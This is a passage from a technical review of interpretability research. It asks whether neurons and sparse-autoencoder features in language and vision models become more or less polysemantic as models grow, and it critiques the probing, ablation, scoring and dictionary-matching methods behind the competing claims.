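People were right about 80% of the time for all nine models, and scale made no practical difference. ConvNeXt and ViT, the newest designs in the study, did slightly worse than GoogLeNet, the smallest model and almost a decade old. Pre-training on 400 million images instead of one million didn't help either. When the examples were artificial images generated to activate the unit as strongly as possible, people did worse overall, and their accuracy tended to be lower for models that were better at classifying images.

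This is good evidence that scale did not make the units of these models easier to interpret, but weaker evidence about polysemanticity. If a unit responds to both cats and cars, the nine example images may include both, and a participant can then easily choose a new picture of a car. The task measures whether people can predict what a unit responds to, while the 80% rule in the SoLU study required a neuron's strongest activations to have a single theme. Participants also chose between images with the most extreme activations available. When Zimmermann and colleagues used images with less extreme activations, performance dropped sharply.

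The largest model was also only about 13 times the size of the smallest, and the models differed in design as well as size. Language models may behave differently, as Neel Nanda suggested in *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?*.

### Why scores might fall as language models grow

OpenAI suggested that scores fall with model size because later layers are harder to explain. In GPT-2 XL, scores did fall in deeper layers. Larger models usually have more layers, so their average could be lower even if their early layers were as easy to explain as a small model's. But this doesn't show why later layers are harder, and the pattern is not universal. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang et al., 2024) explained all 458,752 MLP neurons in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and found that average scores fell from layer 1 to layer 11, then rose again.

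A neuron may also look hard to interpret because the explainer is weak. OpenAI found that better explainers got higher scores and that GPT-4 still wrote worse explanations than people did. Choi and colleagues asked an explainer for five descriptions of one neuron in the last layer of Llama. Four were vague or wrong, such as "mentions of stability, reliability, or questions about the quality of something", and scored between 0.01 and 0.28. The fifth, that the neuron fires on word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", scored 0.86. If they had asked for only one description, the neuron could easily have looked impossible to explain.

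Choi and colleagues therefore generated 25 descriptions of each neuron and kept the best. On a sample of 100 neurons, their descriptions averaged 0.61, against 0.55 for those written by a human expert. They had trained their simulator on descriptions of this kind, which may have helped. With an untrained simulator the scores were 0.38 and 0.34, still far above the 0.151 for GPT-2 XL, although Llama 3.1 8B has about five times as many parameters. This comparison can't establish that Llama's neurons are cleaner, because Choi and colleagues used different texts, scored 20 strong examples for every five random ones, and described each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. It does show that changes in method can be large enough to hide an effect of size. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem with SAE features, where the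 choice of texts, explainer and wording affected scores more than the type of SAE did.

Using the same explainer for every model removes that problem, but the explainer may explain the simple neurons of a small model well and the subtler ones of a large model badly. If a much better explainer were run on the same models and scores fell less steeply with size, the original explainer would be at least partly responsible for the steeper decline. Work since 2023 has mostly addressed other questions. Choi and colleagues studied a single model, and *Breaking the Block* (2025), which covers Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, uses a judge such as GPT-4o to rate SAE features rather than neurons.

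The best evidence that polysemanticity lowers scores comes from another experiment by Bills and colleagues. They started with random directions in the activations of layer 10 and repeatedly adjusted each one to make it easier to explain. In each round, GPT-4 explained the direction and simulated it, and the researchers then shifted the direction to match the simulation more closely. According to Atkinson and Feucht, the resulting directions scored 0.718 on average, while the neurons in the same layer scored 0.147. So GPT-4 could explain some of what the layer represents, but single neurons were a poor way to find it, as one would expect if they are polysemantic. However, the method selects whatever is easiest to explain, so the result doesn't show that most of the layer's features are that clear. The researchers also tested only one layer, and they would need to repeat the comparison at several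 model sizes to tell whether the gap between neurons and directions grows.

A low score for a single neuron means that nobody found a short description that predicts when it fires. The neuron may be polysemantic, it may represent one concept that people have no word for, or the explainer may have missed a simple pattern such as "ab". A high score doesn't rule out polysemanticity. Bricken and colleagues found a neuron that responds to citations, dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean, and it would probably score well if the explainer listed all four.

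## Testing neurons against labelled concepts

Human raters and GPT-4 both start with a neuron and try to describe what it responds to. Researchers can also start with a concept, such as French text, and look for the neurons that detect it, which lets them compare models of different sizes on the same concepts. Gurnee and colleagues did this for the seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Their main trend suggests, if anything, that larger models are less polysemantic, although other researchers later used one of the experiments to argue the opposite.

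### How many neurons a concept takes

Gurnee and colleagues had labels for more than 100 concepts in ten groups. These included human languages, programming languages, parts of speech, simple properties of a token (such as being all digits), two-word terms such as "social security", and facts about people, such as their occupation. For each concept and layer, they trained a probe on many neurons, kept the neurons with the largest weights, trained a new probe on those, and repeated this until one neuron was left. They recorded how well the probes did with 256 or fewer neurons.

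They scored each probe by

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where P (precision) is the share of flagged examples that really have the concept, and R (recall) is the share of examples with the concept that the probe flags. F1 is 1 only if the probe makes no mistakes.

If one neuron detects a concept almost as well as 256 do, the model represents that concept sparsely, meaning that a few neurons are enough to detect it. Concepts often came close to meeting this standard. In a comparison of methods for choosing neurons, the best simple method scored about 0.83 with one neuron and 0.89 with eight, averaged over models and concepts. A single random neuron scored 0.57.

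On average, larger models represented concepts more sparsely. The trend was clear for programming languages and facts about people but nearly absent for parts of speech and two-word terms. The smallest models seemed to have the sparsest representations of some of the simplest token properties.

Some concepts did not correspond to any small set of neurons. Gurnee and colleagues hoped to find a neuron for false statements, but sparse probes did badly on these. Accuracy kept rising until the probe used about 1,000 neurons, when it reached 90% in the best layer. They suspected that even this probe was detecting unexpected endings rather than falsehood.

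A small model can also score low because it never learned the concept. A model that never learned which athletes play ice hockey cannot have a neuron for ice hockey players, even if each of its other neurons responds to a single concept. The larger probes help to tell whether this is the reason. If a probe works much better with 256 neurons than with one, the layer contains the information but spreads it across neurons. The model may not have learned the concept if the probe fails even with 256.

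### The best neuron and the typical neuron

A larger model can score much better on these probes even if a randomly chosen neuron is no less polysemantic, because each score comes from the best neuron for a concept and a larger model has more neurons to choose from. Suppose that, at every size, one neuron in 100,000 is a clean detector for a given concept. Pythia 70M has 12,288 neurons, so it would have about a 12% chance of containing such a detector. Pythia 6.9B has 524,288, so it would contain about five on average and almost certainly at least one.

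The best neuron could even improve while the typical one got worse, as in the mathematical model of Dravid and colleagues.

A high probe score doesn't prove that the chosen neuron is monosemantic, either. For the two-word terms, Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that fire on, for example, "prime factors" but not on "prime" or "factors" in other pairs. Many neurons made this distinction almost perfectly, but when run on much more text, they also fired on a huge variety of unrelated phrases. One, in the second layer of Pythia 70M, fired on "prime factors", but 16 of its 20 strongest activations in 10 billion tokens were on German words beginning with "Schönhe".

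Polysemantic neurons can still be useful in combination. In Pythia 1B, the researchers found three that fire on "social security". Each also fires on many other phrases, but those phrases differ from neuron to neuron. When the researchers added the three activations, "social security" produced a higher total than nearly everything else they tried. A probe using all three neurons therefore detects the phrase very well.

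This arrangement suits short phrases because only one of them can end at a given token. If neuron A responds to phrases 1 and 2, neuron B to phrases 1 and 3, and neuron C to phrases 1 and 4, then phrase 1 activates all three neurons and each of the other phrases activates one. Phrases 2, 3 and 4 cannot end at the same token, so they cannot together activate all three neurons and be mistaken for phrase 1. The number of useful phrases is also enormous, so sharing neurons among them is useful in a model of any size. Gurnee and colleagues show examples of neurons that fire on unrelated phrases in all seven Pythia models.

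Even for broad concepts, the score depends on what the labelled examples leave out. One neuron detected the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95, but less than half of its activations were on titles. Nearly all the others were on section headings, which were so rare among the random counterexamples that they hardly affected the score. This neuron responded to a concept only slightly broader than its label, but the score could have been just as high if the other activations had been on unrelated text.

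### Rare concepts and split concepts

Gurnee and colleagues suggest two main reasons why concepts follow different trends. One is the quantization model of scaling, in which models learn the most useful features first and larger models also learn less useful ones. Even Pythia 70M needs to recognise nouns and verbs, so larger models have little to add there. But Pythia 70M may lack the capacity for a neuron that detects hockey players, so that neuron would appear only in larger models. On this account, concepts that a small model lacks or represents poorly become sparser with size, while basic concepts stay as they are.

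The other reason is feature splitting, in which a larger model replaces one coarse feature with several finer ones. In the paper's example, a small model might have one neuron for all text in capital letters, while a larger model might have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and people shouting on the internet.

Suppose that abbreviations make up 50% of the capitalised tokens, Python constants 30% and shouting 20%. In the small model, one neuron detects capitals with an F1 of 1. The large model has a separate neuron for each of the three kinds. As a detector of capitals, its abbreviation neuron has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, so its F1 is 0.67. Adding the neuron for constants raises the F1 to 0.89, and adding the one for shouting raises it to 1.

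| Neurons in the probe | F1, small model | F1, large model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |

By this measure, the large model represents capitals less sparsely. But none of its three neurons is polysemantic, and each is more informative than the small model's neuron. If the probe had tested for Python constants instead, the large model would have scored as the sparser of the two.

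Splitting would explain why the smallest models do best on some simple properties of tokens, but the neurons for kinds of capitals are hypothetical. Gurnee and colleagues suggest testing for splitting by checking whether the summed activations of a few fine-grained neurons reproduce those of one coarse neuron. Without such a test, splitting is hard to tell from superposition, since in both cases one neuron detects the concept poorly and several together detect it well. The pattern of activity can help, because if neurons have split a concept, only one should fire on each example, whereas the three "social security" neurons fire together.

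That check fails if a concept is a combination of others. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons for a person's gender, whether the person is alive, and particular sports. A probe for living female footballers would need three of these neurons, and all three would fire together, as in superposition, even if each were monosemantic.

New features and splitting push the results in opposite directions, so the average trend depends partly on which concepts the researchers chose. Including more obscure facts would probably have favoured the large models more strongly, while including more properties like capital letters would have favoured the small ones. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that labels suited to one model size may not suit another. They also studied only one model family, trained on one collection of text.

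### The French neuron

The claim that monosemanticity declines with size is based mainly on a different experiment in the same paper, in which Gurnee and colleagues fixed a French neuron at zero. This increased the loss on French by 8% on average in Pythia 70M, but by only 0.2% in Pythia 6.9B.

In *Learning from Emergence*, Wang, Di and colleagues (2024) repeated this experiment on Pythia models with 70 million, 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, and also found a smaller effect in the larger models. They took this as a hint that monosemanticity declines as models grow. They proposed that this decline helps explain why larger models perform better, and designed a training method that discourages monosemantic neurons.

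However, the experiment measures how much the model depends on one neuron, not how many things the neuron responds to. Wang and colleagues report that the neurons were typically monosemantic at all three model sizes, since removing them greatly increased loss only on French. The effect on French became smaller, but it did not spread to the other languages.

Redundancy would produce the same result. Suppose a small model has one monosemantic French neuron and a large model has 40 identical ones, each contributing a fortieth of the effect. Removing one of the 40 would do a fortieth of the damage of removing the small model's only one, even though the large model has more monosemantic French neurons.

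This kind of dilution could account for the measured fall without any change in polysemanticity. Pythia 6.9B has about 43 times as many neurons as Pythia 70M. If it spread its handling of French over 43 times as many neurons, we would expect the effect of removing one to fall from 8% to about 0.19%. The measured figure is 0.2%, though the close match may be a coincidence because the comparison uses only one neuron at each size.

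Some of the extra neurons might respond to French verbs and others to French legal documents, which would be feature splitting. The larger model also has 32 layers instead of six, so later layers have more opportunities to make up for a missing signal. The larger model could also represent French partly through polysemantic neurons, as Wang and colleagues suppose. The experiment cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

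Gurnee and colleagues found a similar ambiguity with neurons for facts about people. Removing single neurons that tracked gender, occupation or whether someone was alive had very little effect on the model's answers. The researchers suggested that other neurons might serve the same function, or that the model might have already computed the fact before these neurons responded to it.

A better test would find every neuron that responds to French, remove them one at a time and then all together, and check how selective each one is. Sparse probes do not automatically find every such neuron. Adding a second neuron that fires on the same texts barely improves a probe that already uses one good French neuron, so the probe may leave out the second even if the model relies on both. Gurnee and colleagues note that listing them all would require repeatedly excluding the neurons already chosen and running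 the search again.

### Scoring neurons without labels

To discourage monosemantic neurons during training, Wang and colleagues needed a quick way to identify them. They reasoned that a monosemantic neuron rarely fires, because its feature is rare, and that its activation is far from its average when it does. They therefore gave each activation the score

score = (z − z̄)² / S²

where z is the neuron's activation on the current input, z̄ its mean over earlier inputs and S² its variance over those inputs. The score is the squared distance from the mean, in standard deviations. It doesn't require a list of concepts, so it is cheap enough to compute throughout training.

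Follow-up work in 2025 used the score to compare models by sampling 1,000 random neurons at each size. Whether a difference in scores reflects a difference in polysemanticity depends on what the neurons respond to. Take a collection of texts in nine equally common languages, and a neuron whose activation is 1 when it fires and 0 otherwise. If it fires on a share p of the texts, its mean is p and its variance is p(1 − p), so its score when it fires is

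(1 − p)² / (p(1 − p)) = (1 − p) / p

A neuron that fires only on French has p = 1/9 and scores 8 on French. A neuron that fires on French and Greek has p = 2/9 and scores 3.5 on both. In these two cases, the more selective neuron scores higher, as it should.

If a neuron fires on legal text in any language, and legal text is equally common in all nine languages, the neuron's average score in each language is about 1. This is because the squared distance of its activation from the mean averages out to its variance within each language.

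| Neuron | Average score on French | Unrelated features |
|---|---|---|
| French only | 8 | 1 |
| French and Greek | 3.5 | 2 |
| Legal text in any language | 1 | 1 |

The legal neuron is as monosemantic as the French one, but a researcher who sorts the texts by language would give it the lowest score in the table. If larger models have more neurons for concepts outside the list of labels, their scores on the labelled concepts will fall even if every neuron is monosemantic. We would expect something like this if larger models learn a greater number of rare, specialised features.

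Part of the problem is the definition. Wang and colleagues formally define a neuron as monosemantic if it fires on all inputs in one category and on no others, where the categories do not overlap and together cover every input. Any neuron whose concept cuts across the categories fails this test. A neuron for French verbs also fails if the category is French, because it does not fire on the rest of the French text.

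Without labels, the score measures how rarely a neuron fires, so leaving them out doesn't solve the problem. A neuron that responds to three unrelated topics, each in one text out of 1,000, fires on 0.3% of texts and scores about 332 when it does. That is more than 40 times the score of the French neuron, even though only the French neuron is monosemantic. If the extra features in larger models are rare, those models' neurons could be more polysemantic and still score higher.

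Averaging over all the texts does not help either, because the average is about 1 for every neuron. The French neuron scores 8 on French and 1/8 on each of the other eight languages, so its average is (8 + 1)/9 = 1. Any comparison between models therefore depends on which texts or activations the researchers select.

Random sampling estimates the share of neurons that are clean, not the number. If 1% of the neurons in Pythia 70M were clean and only 0.1% of those in Pythia 2.8B, the larger model would still have more clean neurons, about 328 compared with about 123.

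### Reading superposition from the weights

Yan, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?*, disputed the claim of a decline with size using a measure based on a neuron's weights instead of its activations. A neuron multiplies the numbers it reads by a list of weights w, adds a constant b (the bias), and passes the result through the nonlinear function. The measure is

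b × ‖w‖

where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. The more negative the product, the more superposition it supposedly indicates.

The idea comes from a simple construction by Gurnee and colleagues, in which n features are spaced equally around a circle and only one is active at a time. The network recovers each feature as in the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, with b as the added constant. Adding features brings neighbouring directions closer together, so the active feature's projection onto a neighbour's direction becomes almost as large as the projection onto its own. The network then needs a strongly negative b to cancel the neighbour's signal and large weights to preserve the correct one.

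To make the correct reading 1 and the neighbour's reading 0, the weights and bias must satisfy

‖w‖² = 1 / (1 − cos(2π/n))

b = −cos(2π/n) / (1 − cos(2π/n))

The product b × ‖w‖ is then about −0.5 for five features, −1.4 for six and −17.7 for twelve. (Both papers print the formula for the product as cos(2π/n)/(cos(2π/n) − 1), which is the value of b alone. Since b also falls as n rises, this doesn't affect the argument.)

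Gurnee and colleagues computed the product for every neuron in the Pythia models and found signs of much more superposition in roughly the first quarter of the layers. This fits the finding that early layers contain many neurons for short phrases, while neurons for broad contexts such as French are mostly in the middle layers.

Yan and colleagues found no consistent trend across model sizes. By this measure, Pythia 410M is more monosemantic than Pythia 6.9B, as Wang and colleagues would expect, but Pythia 1B is less monosemantic than Pythia 1.4B. The GPT-2 models with 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters are more monosemantic than the one with 355 million. GPT-Neo 2.7B, a larger model of similar design, is less monosemantic than all three GPT-2 models. However, it comes from another developer and was trained on different text, and Yan and colleagues warn that such differences can make comparisons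 between models unreliable.

The results don't fit a steady decline well, but the measure is indirect. Gurnee and colleagues point out that their construction describes features stored in a small space, not neurons that compute more features than there are neurons, and that something other than superposition could produce the same pattern in the weights. The length of a weight vector can also depend on the model's width and training settings, which often vary with size. The measure doesn't work on models whose MLPs have no bias, such as Llama.

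The inconsistent trend in the weights also doesn't directly address the argument from the French neuron. Yan and colleagues say that Gurnee and colleagues' plots of this product inspired Wang and colleagues, but Wang and colleagues' experiment was to remove the French neuron. The trend casts doubt on their conclusion, but it doesn't explain, as redundancy could, why removing the neuron matters less in larger models.

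Yan and colleagues also tested whether better performance requires less monosemanticity. They fine-tuned GPT-2 models with direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Afterwards, the earlier layers were more monosemantic and the later ones less so, according to the weight-based measure. Fine-tuning did not change the number of neurons, so training alone can shift this kind of measure. This makes it hard to compare models of different sizes if they were also fine-tuned differently.

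### One word with two meanings

Some apparent polysemanticity comes from words that have more than one meaning. A neuron that fires on "bank" in sentences about loans and in sentences about rivers may be detecting the word itself rather than two unrelated concepts. If so, the neuron has one feature, and its behaviour is not evidence that the model lacked the capacity to represent two features separately.

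Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, measured how much this matters in nine models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters. They used 407 ambiguous words from a collection of sentences in which people had marked the meaning of each word, and compared the MLP activations on pairs of sentences:

| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same word | "bank" (finance) twice | "bank" (finance) and "bank" (river) |
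| Different word | two synonyms | two unrelated words |

If meaning mattered most, synonyms would produce more similar activations than one word used in two senses. In all nine models, the opposite was true. In Llama 2 70B, the average similarity was 0.117 for the same word with different meanings and 0.076 for synonyms. They summarised the difference as a ratio,

R = (same word, different meaning − synonyms) / (same word, same meaning − unrelated words)

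where each term is an average similarity. R is above 0 if a shared word matters more than a shared meaning, and 1 if the word accounts for all of the similarity. It was highest in the first layer and generally lower in deeper ones. In GPT-2 small, it fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last.

Pythia's first layer could hardly behave otherwise, because its MLP receives only the current token, as Gurnee and colleagues note, and so cannot use surrounding words to tell one kind of bank from the other. R still varies somewhat with size in this layer. It is 0.84 for Pythia 1B and 0.91 for both Pythia 6.9B and Pythia 12B. A measure of polysemanticity that does not account for word identity could show a slight trend with size from this variation alone, at least in the first layer.

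Ait Hou and Hwa then applied standard polysemanticity scores to their sentences. About 57% of the input pairs that activated the neurons flagged as polysemantic shared a word and did not represent two different concepts. The researchers had built the dataset around ambiguous words, so this percentage does not apply to polysemanticity in general. When they corrected the scores for word identity in GPT-2, only 6.5% of the flagged neurons in one middle layer, and 10.4% on average across layers, were no longer flagged. They call this a conservative lower bound because the correction covered only the 50 strongest detectors for each word.

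Most of the flagged neurons thus remained polysemantic after the correction. The problem is more serious for comparisons between models, where a difference of a few percentage points in the share of polysemantic neurons could be mistaken for an effect of model size. Ait Hou and Hwa did not compare that share across their nine models, so we cannot tell from their results whether the corrected share would rise or fall with model size.

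The amount of training may also matter. According to *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024), features for ambiguous words at first respond to the word whatever it means, and some later narrow to its most prominent meaning. A feature for "firm", for example, could at first respond to both the adjective and the noun for a company, and later to only one of them. The Pythia models all had the same amount of training, so they are safer to compare in this respect than models from families where the amount varies with size.

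### How a hypothesis became a citation

Despite these uncertainties, some later papers cite the decline of monosemanticity as established. For example, *Probing the Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Polysemantic Interventions* (Gong, Lai and Song, 2025) introduces polysemanticity as "increasingly prevalent as models scale", citing Wang and colleagues and two other papers.

Wang and colleagues more cautiously called the link between declining monosemanticity and better performance a hypothesis, and described the result of removing the French neuron only as a hint of it. They tested their new training method on language, images and physics simulations to see whether discouraging monosemantic neurons improves a model. Even a clear improvement would not show that ordinary training produces fewer of these neurons in larger models than in smaller ones.

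They also wrote that monosemantic neurons are "sparser" in larger models, citing Gurnee and colleagues and Bricken and colleagues. In context, they seem to mean rarer. But when Gurnee and colleagues reported that sparsity increases with size, they meant that a probe needs fewer neurons to detect a concept in a larger model, which makes it easier to find a single neuron that stands for it. Bricken and colleagues studied only a one-layer model and had no larger one to compare it with.

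## Sparse autoencoders and the difficulty of comparing models of different sizes

To deal with polysemantic neurons, many researchers from 2023 on trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to find features that a layer spreads over many neurons. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports that SAE features for Pythia 70M had higher automatic explanation scores than the alternatives tested. The scores dropped when the test used only random text, but the SAE features still scored highest, especially in early layers.

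With sparse autoencoders, researchers can compare models by how cleanly their dictionary entries match concepts, instead of by how many features share a neuron. But while a model's design determines how many neurons it has, researchers choose how many entries its dictionary has and how many can be active at once. Both choices affect how cleanly the entries appear to match concepts, so a difference between a small and a large model may come from their dictionaries rather than the models themselves.

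### What the researcher chooses

A common type of SAE, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, applied to GPT-4, computes

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b))

x̂ = W_dec z + b

where x is the activation vector and x̂ the attempt to rebuild it. The matrix W_enc gives every dictionary entry a score, and TopK keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one entry. Training minimises the squared distance between x and x̂. Because k sets the number of active entries directly, this type doesn't need the usual penalty on their total strength, which also makes the strengths come out too small.

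Three numbers describe such an SAE: the dictionary size and the number of active entries, which the researcher picks, and the reconstruction error, which training determines. Gao and colleagues divide this error by the error from always predicting the average activation, so a perfect SAE scores 0 and a useless one about 1.

A low error with few active entries doesn't guarantee that the entries mean anything. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary could rebuild every activation perfectly with one active entry, by having an entry for every possible activation. A dictionary's nominal size can also overstate how many entries it uses, because some stop firing during training. Gao and colleagues cite one with 34 million entries, of which only 12 million were still in use.

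Dictionary size also affects what kind of features an SAE finds. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example with coloured shapes. A small dictionary might have entries for circle, square, red, blue and green, and use two of them for each coloured shape. A larger one might have six entries, such as "red circle" and "blue square", and use only one at a time. The larger dictionary gives a sparser description of each coloured shape but has no separate entry for red.

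*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) compares dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 entries for the same layer of Gemma 2 2B. Adding some of the larger dictionary's entries to the smaller one improved its reconstructions, so those entries captured information the smaller dictionary had missed. Other entries resembled ones the smaller dictionary already had, and adding them tended to make its reconstructions worse. Since one layer can yield different features at different dictionary sizes, finding different features in two models doesn't prove that the models differ.

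A dictionary that is too small can make a model's monosemantic features look polysemantic. In *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026) consider a model that represents three concepts, A, B and C, at right angles. The dictionary has only two entries, and both can be active at once. It could represent B and C separately and ignore A, or use one entry for C and another for A and B together. The second option gives a lower error whenever B occurs more often with A than without it. Someone studying the dictionary would then find a polysemantic entry, although the model itself keeps the three concepts separate. If a larger model has more features, giving it the same dictionary size as a small model would make this problem worse.

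### Four ways to match two models

To compare two models fairly, a researcher could give their dictionaries the same number of entries, the same number of entries per dimension of the residual stream, or the same number of active entries. Another option is to adjust the dictionaries until their reconstruction errors are equal. Suppose that the small model has a width of 1,000 and the large one a width of 4,000. All the numbers in this table are made up, including the share of entries that a judge considers clean:

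| Dictionary | Entries | Entries per dimension | Active entries | Error | Clean entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 16,000 | 16 | 50 | 0.20 | 70% |
| Large model, A | 16,000 | 4 | 50 | 0.35 | 60% |
| Large model, B | 64,000 | 16 | 50 | 0.28 | 75% |
| Large model, C | 64,000 | 16 | 150 | 0.20 | 62% |
| Large model, D | 1,000,000 | 250 | 50 | 0.20 | 85% |

The large model looks less interpretable than the small one when their dictionaries have the same number of entries (A), but more interpretable when they have the same number per dimension and the same number active (B). Matching only the number of active entries or only the error doesn't determine which model looks more interpretable. A, B and D all have 50 active entries, but A and B have opposite results. C and D both reach an error of 0.20, C by using more entries at once and D by having a much larger dictionary, and their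 results are also opposite. Counting clean entries instead of taking their share changes the result for C, which has about 39,700 clean entries compared with 11,200 in the small model's dictionary.

Each kind of matching assumes something about the models. Using the same number of entries per dimension assumes that the number of features grows in proportion to width. If it grew almost as fast as the number of parameters, as Adler and Shavit's theory suggests, the larger model's dictionary would be far too small. Using the same number of active entries assumes that a typical token involves the same number of features in both models.

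Comparing two models at the same reconstruction error assumes that the part the SAE fails to rebuild matters equally in both. That part can matter a lot. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the reconstructions from a 16-million-entry SAE, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of its computing power. Yet the SAE scored 98.2% on a common measure that compares how much the reconstructions worsen predictions with how much setting the activations to zero worsens them.

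In practice, researchers match dictionaries in different ways:

- *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) uses SAEs with 16,384 entries for Gemma 3 models with 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters. That is about 14 entries per dimension in the smallest model and 3 in the largest.
- *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a collection of SAEs from Alibaba's Qwen team, has 16 entries per dimension for all its standard models, from 1.7 to 27 billion parameters, with either 50 or 100 active.
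- *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) uses 32 entries per dimension for Qwen3-0.6B, or 32,768 in total, but only 26,624 entries for Qwen3-4B. The smaller model therefore has the larger dictionary.

None of these projects was designed to rank models by how clean their features are, so the choices aren't mistakes. The first tested how well the labels of SAE entries carry over to other languages, scripts and wordings, and found the same overall pattern at all three sizes. That is some evidence that small and large models are similar, but it doesn't show that their entries are equally monosemantic.

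Even *Qwen-Scope*, with its consistent ratio, isn't ideal for studying size. The SAEs for its 27-billion-parameter model come from a version fine-tuned to follow instructions, but those for the smaller models do not. The type of SAE can also differ between models. Barez and colleagues note that in models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, the ranking of SAE types depends strongly on the metric.

### Larger models need larger dictionaries

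The clearest result on size comes from Gao and colleagues, who trained SAEs on a series of models with the same design and training setup as GPT-4. With the number of active entries fixed at 32, larger models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error, and their error fell more slowly as the dictionary grew.

We would expect this if larger models represent more features, but there are other explanations. A larger model may have more features active on each token, in which case 32 entries would leave more of them out, whatever the size of the dictionary. Some of what the SAE has to rebuild may also not be sparse features. Gao and colleagues found that random noise is much harder for an SAE to rebuild, and that adding entries to the dictionary hardly helps. If larger models have more noise-like structure in their activations, they could need larger dictionaries without having more features.

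For GPT-4, Gao and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts the error from the size of the dictionary and the number of active entries. With 32 active entries, it gives an error of about 0.42 for 131,072 entries, 0.30 for 16 million and 0.20 for an unlimited number. If SAEs for a smaller model reached an error of 0.15 with 32 active entries, no dictionary for GPT-4 could match that without more active entries. The two models could then not be compared at both equal error and equal sparsity.

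Even if larger models have more features, the result doesn't show whether the number of features grows faster than the number of neurons or dimensions.

### One dictionary for ten models

Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025), in *The Birth of Knowledge*, avoided the matching problem by using the same dictionary for ten Pythia models, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They ran 26,074 multiple-choice questions from academic tests through Pythia 12B and recorded the activations at each question's last token. They trained an SAE with 512 entries on these activations, allowing only one entry to be active per question. A language model labelled the entries, and the researchers kept those whose labels predicted when they were active with an F1 above 0.9. They matched these entries to nine subjects, such as physics and law.

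Because the smaller models have fewer dimensions and different coordinates, Sawmya and colleagues rotated each model's activations to match Pythia 12B's as closely as possible on the same questions, then applied the 12B dictionary. Models with fewer than 200 million parameters activated under 5% of the concepts. Pythia 410M activated about 95%, and most larger models came close to 100%. They suggest that a model needs a certain capacity to store these concepts.

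However, this method tests whether a small model has the large model's features, not whether it has clean features of its own. Pythia 160M might represent physics well, but in a way that no rotation can align with Pythia 12B's representation.

The rotation also starts to fit better at about the same model size as the jump in concepts. Sawmya and colleagues checked whether pairs of questions that were similar in Pythia 12B were also similar in the rotated activations. The correlation was only 0.34 for the 14-million-parameter model, rose sharply from 410 million on, and exceeded 0.95 from 2.8 billion. A second measure of fit was above 0.9 at every size, so the rotation worked at least partly for the small models. But some of the jump could still come from poor alignment instead of missing concepts. Training a separate SAE on each small model and looking for entries on the same nine subjects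 would help to distinguish the two explanations.

An active entry can also be polysemantic. One entry that the researchers matched to chemistry is labeled "Free Radicals and Psychoanalysis" and has an F1 score of 1.

### Good scores for untrained models

SAEs can also score well on untrained models. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. They used 64 entries per dimension and 32 active entries at every model size.

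For each SAE, the researchers had Llama 3.1 70B write explanations of 100 entries. They then showed it texts with some tokens marked and asked it to judge from the explanation whether these were the tokens that activated the entry. In many settings, the random models scored close to the trained ones. Both scored much higher than a control where each token got a new random vector every time it appeared.

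A random network still turns the same word into the same vector every time, so an SAE can find an entry that fires only on that word, and such an entry is very easy to explain. In the trained models, entries in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract features, while in the random models they mostly still responded to only one or a few. The explanation scores did not reflect this difference.

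The scores rose with model size, even for the random models. Because the number of entries per dimension was constant, the dictionaries grew from 32,768 entries for Pythia 70M to 262,144 for Pythia 6.9B. Heap and colleagues suspect that entries in larger dictionaries are more specific and therefore easier to recognise. Since a similar rise occurs without training, the rise in the trained models does not by itself show that larger models are more interpretable.

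Subtracting the random model's score from the trained model's could reverse the ranking and put small models first, because the gap between the two scores was clearer in small models such as Pythia 70M and narrower in large ones. That ranking would also be unreliable, because the score cannot exceed 1, which leaves less room for a gap when both models score highly.

Other measures separate trained from random models better. *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for SAEs, includes a comparison of Pythia 1B with a random version. The trained model did significantly better on most tests, especially on detecting labelled concepts from a few entries, but only slightly better on automatic explanation scores. The random model did better on one test, though this may be because the test's probes were much less accurate on that model to begin with. A comparison across sizes needs a random baseline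 for each model, and would be more informative if it used a test that the random models fail.

### Whether the scores track polysemanticity

Since researchers can't check a measure of polysemanticity against a model's true features, Mencattini and colleagues looked for a rule that any valid measure should follow. They proved that allowing an SAE more error or more active entries can lower but never raise the minimum polysemanticity it could achieve.

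They then applied this to nine *SAEBench* scores for Gemma SAEs. They looked at pairs in which the first SAE had no more error and no more active entries than the second, and expected the first to look at least as polysemantic. Guessing would get half the pairs wrong. For TopK SAEs, automatic explanation scores were wrong in 89% of pairs. The best of the nine scores, which measures how well labelled concepts can be detected from a few entries, was wrong in 35%.

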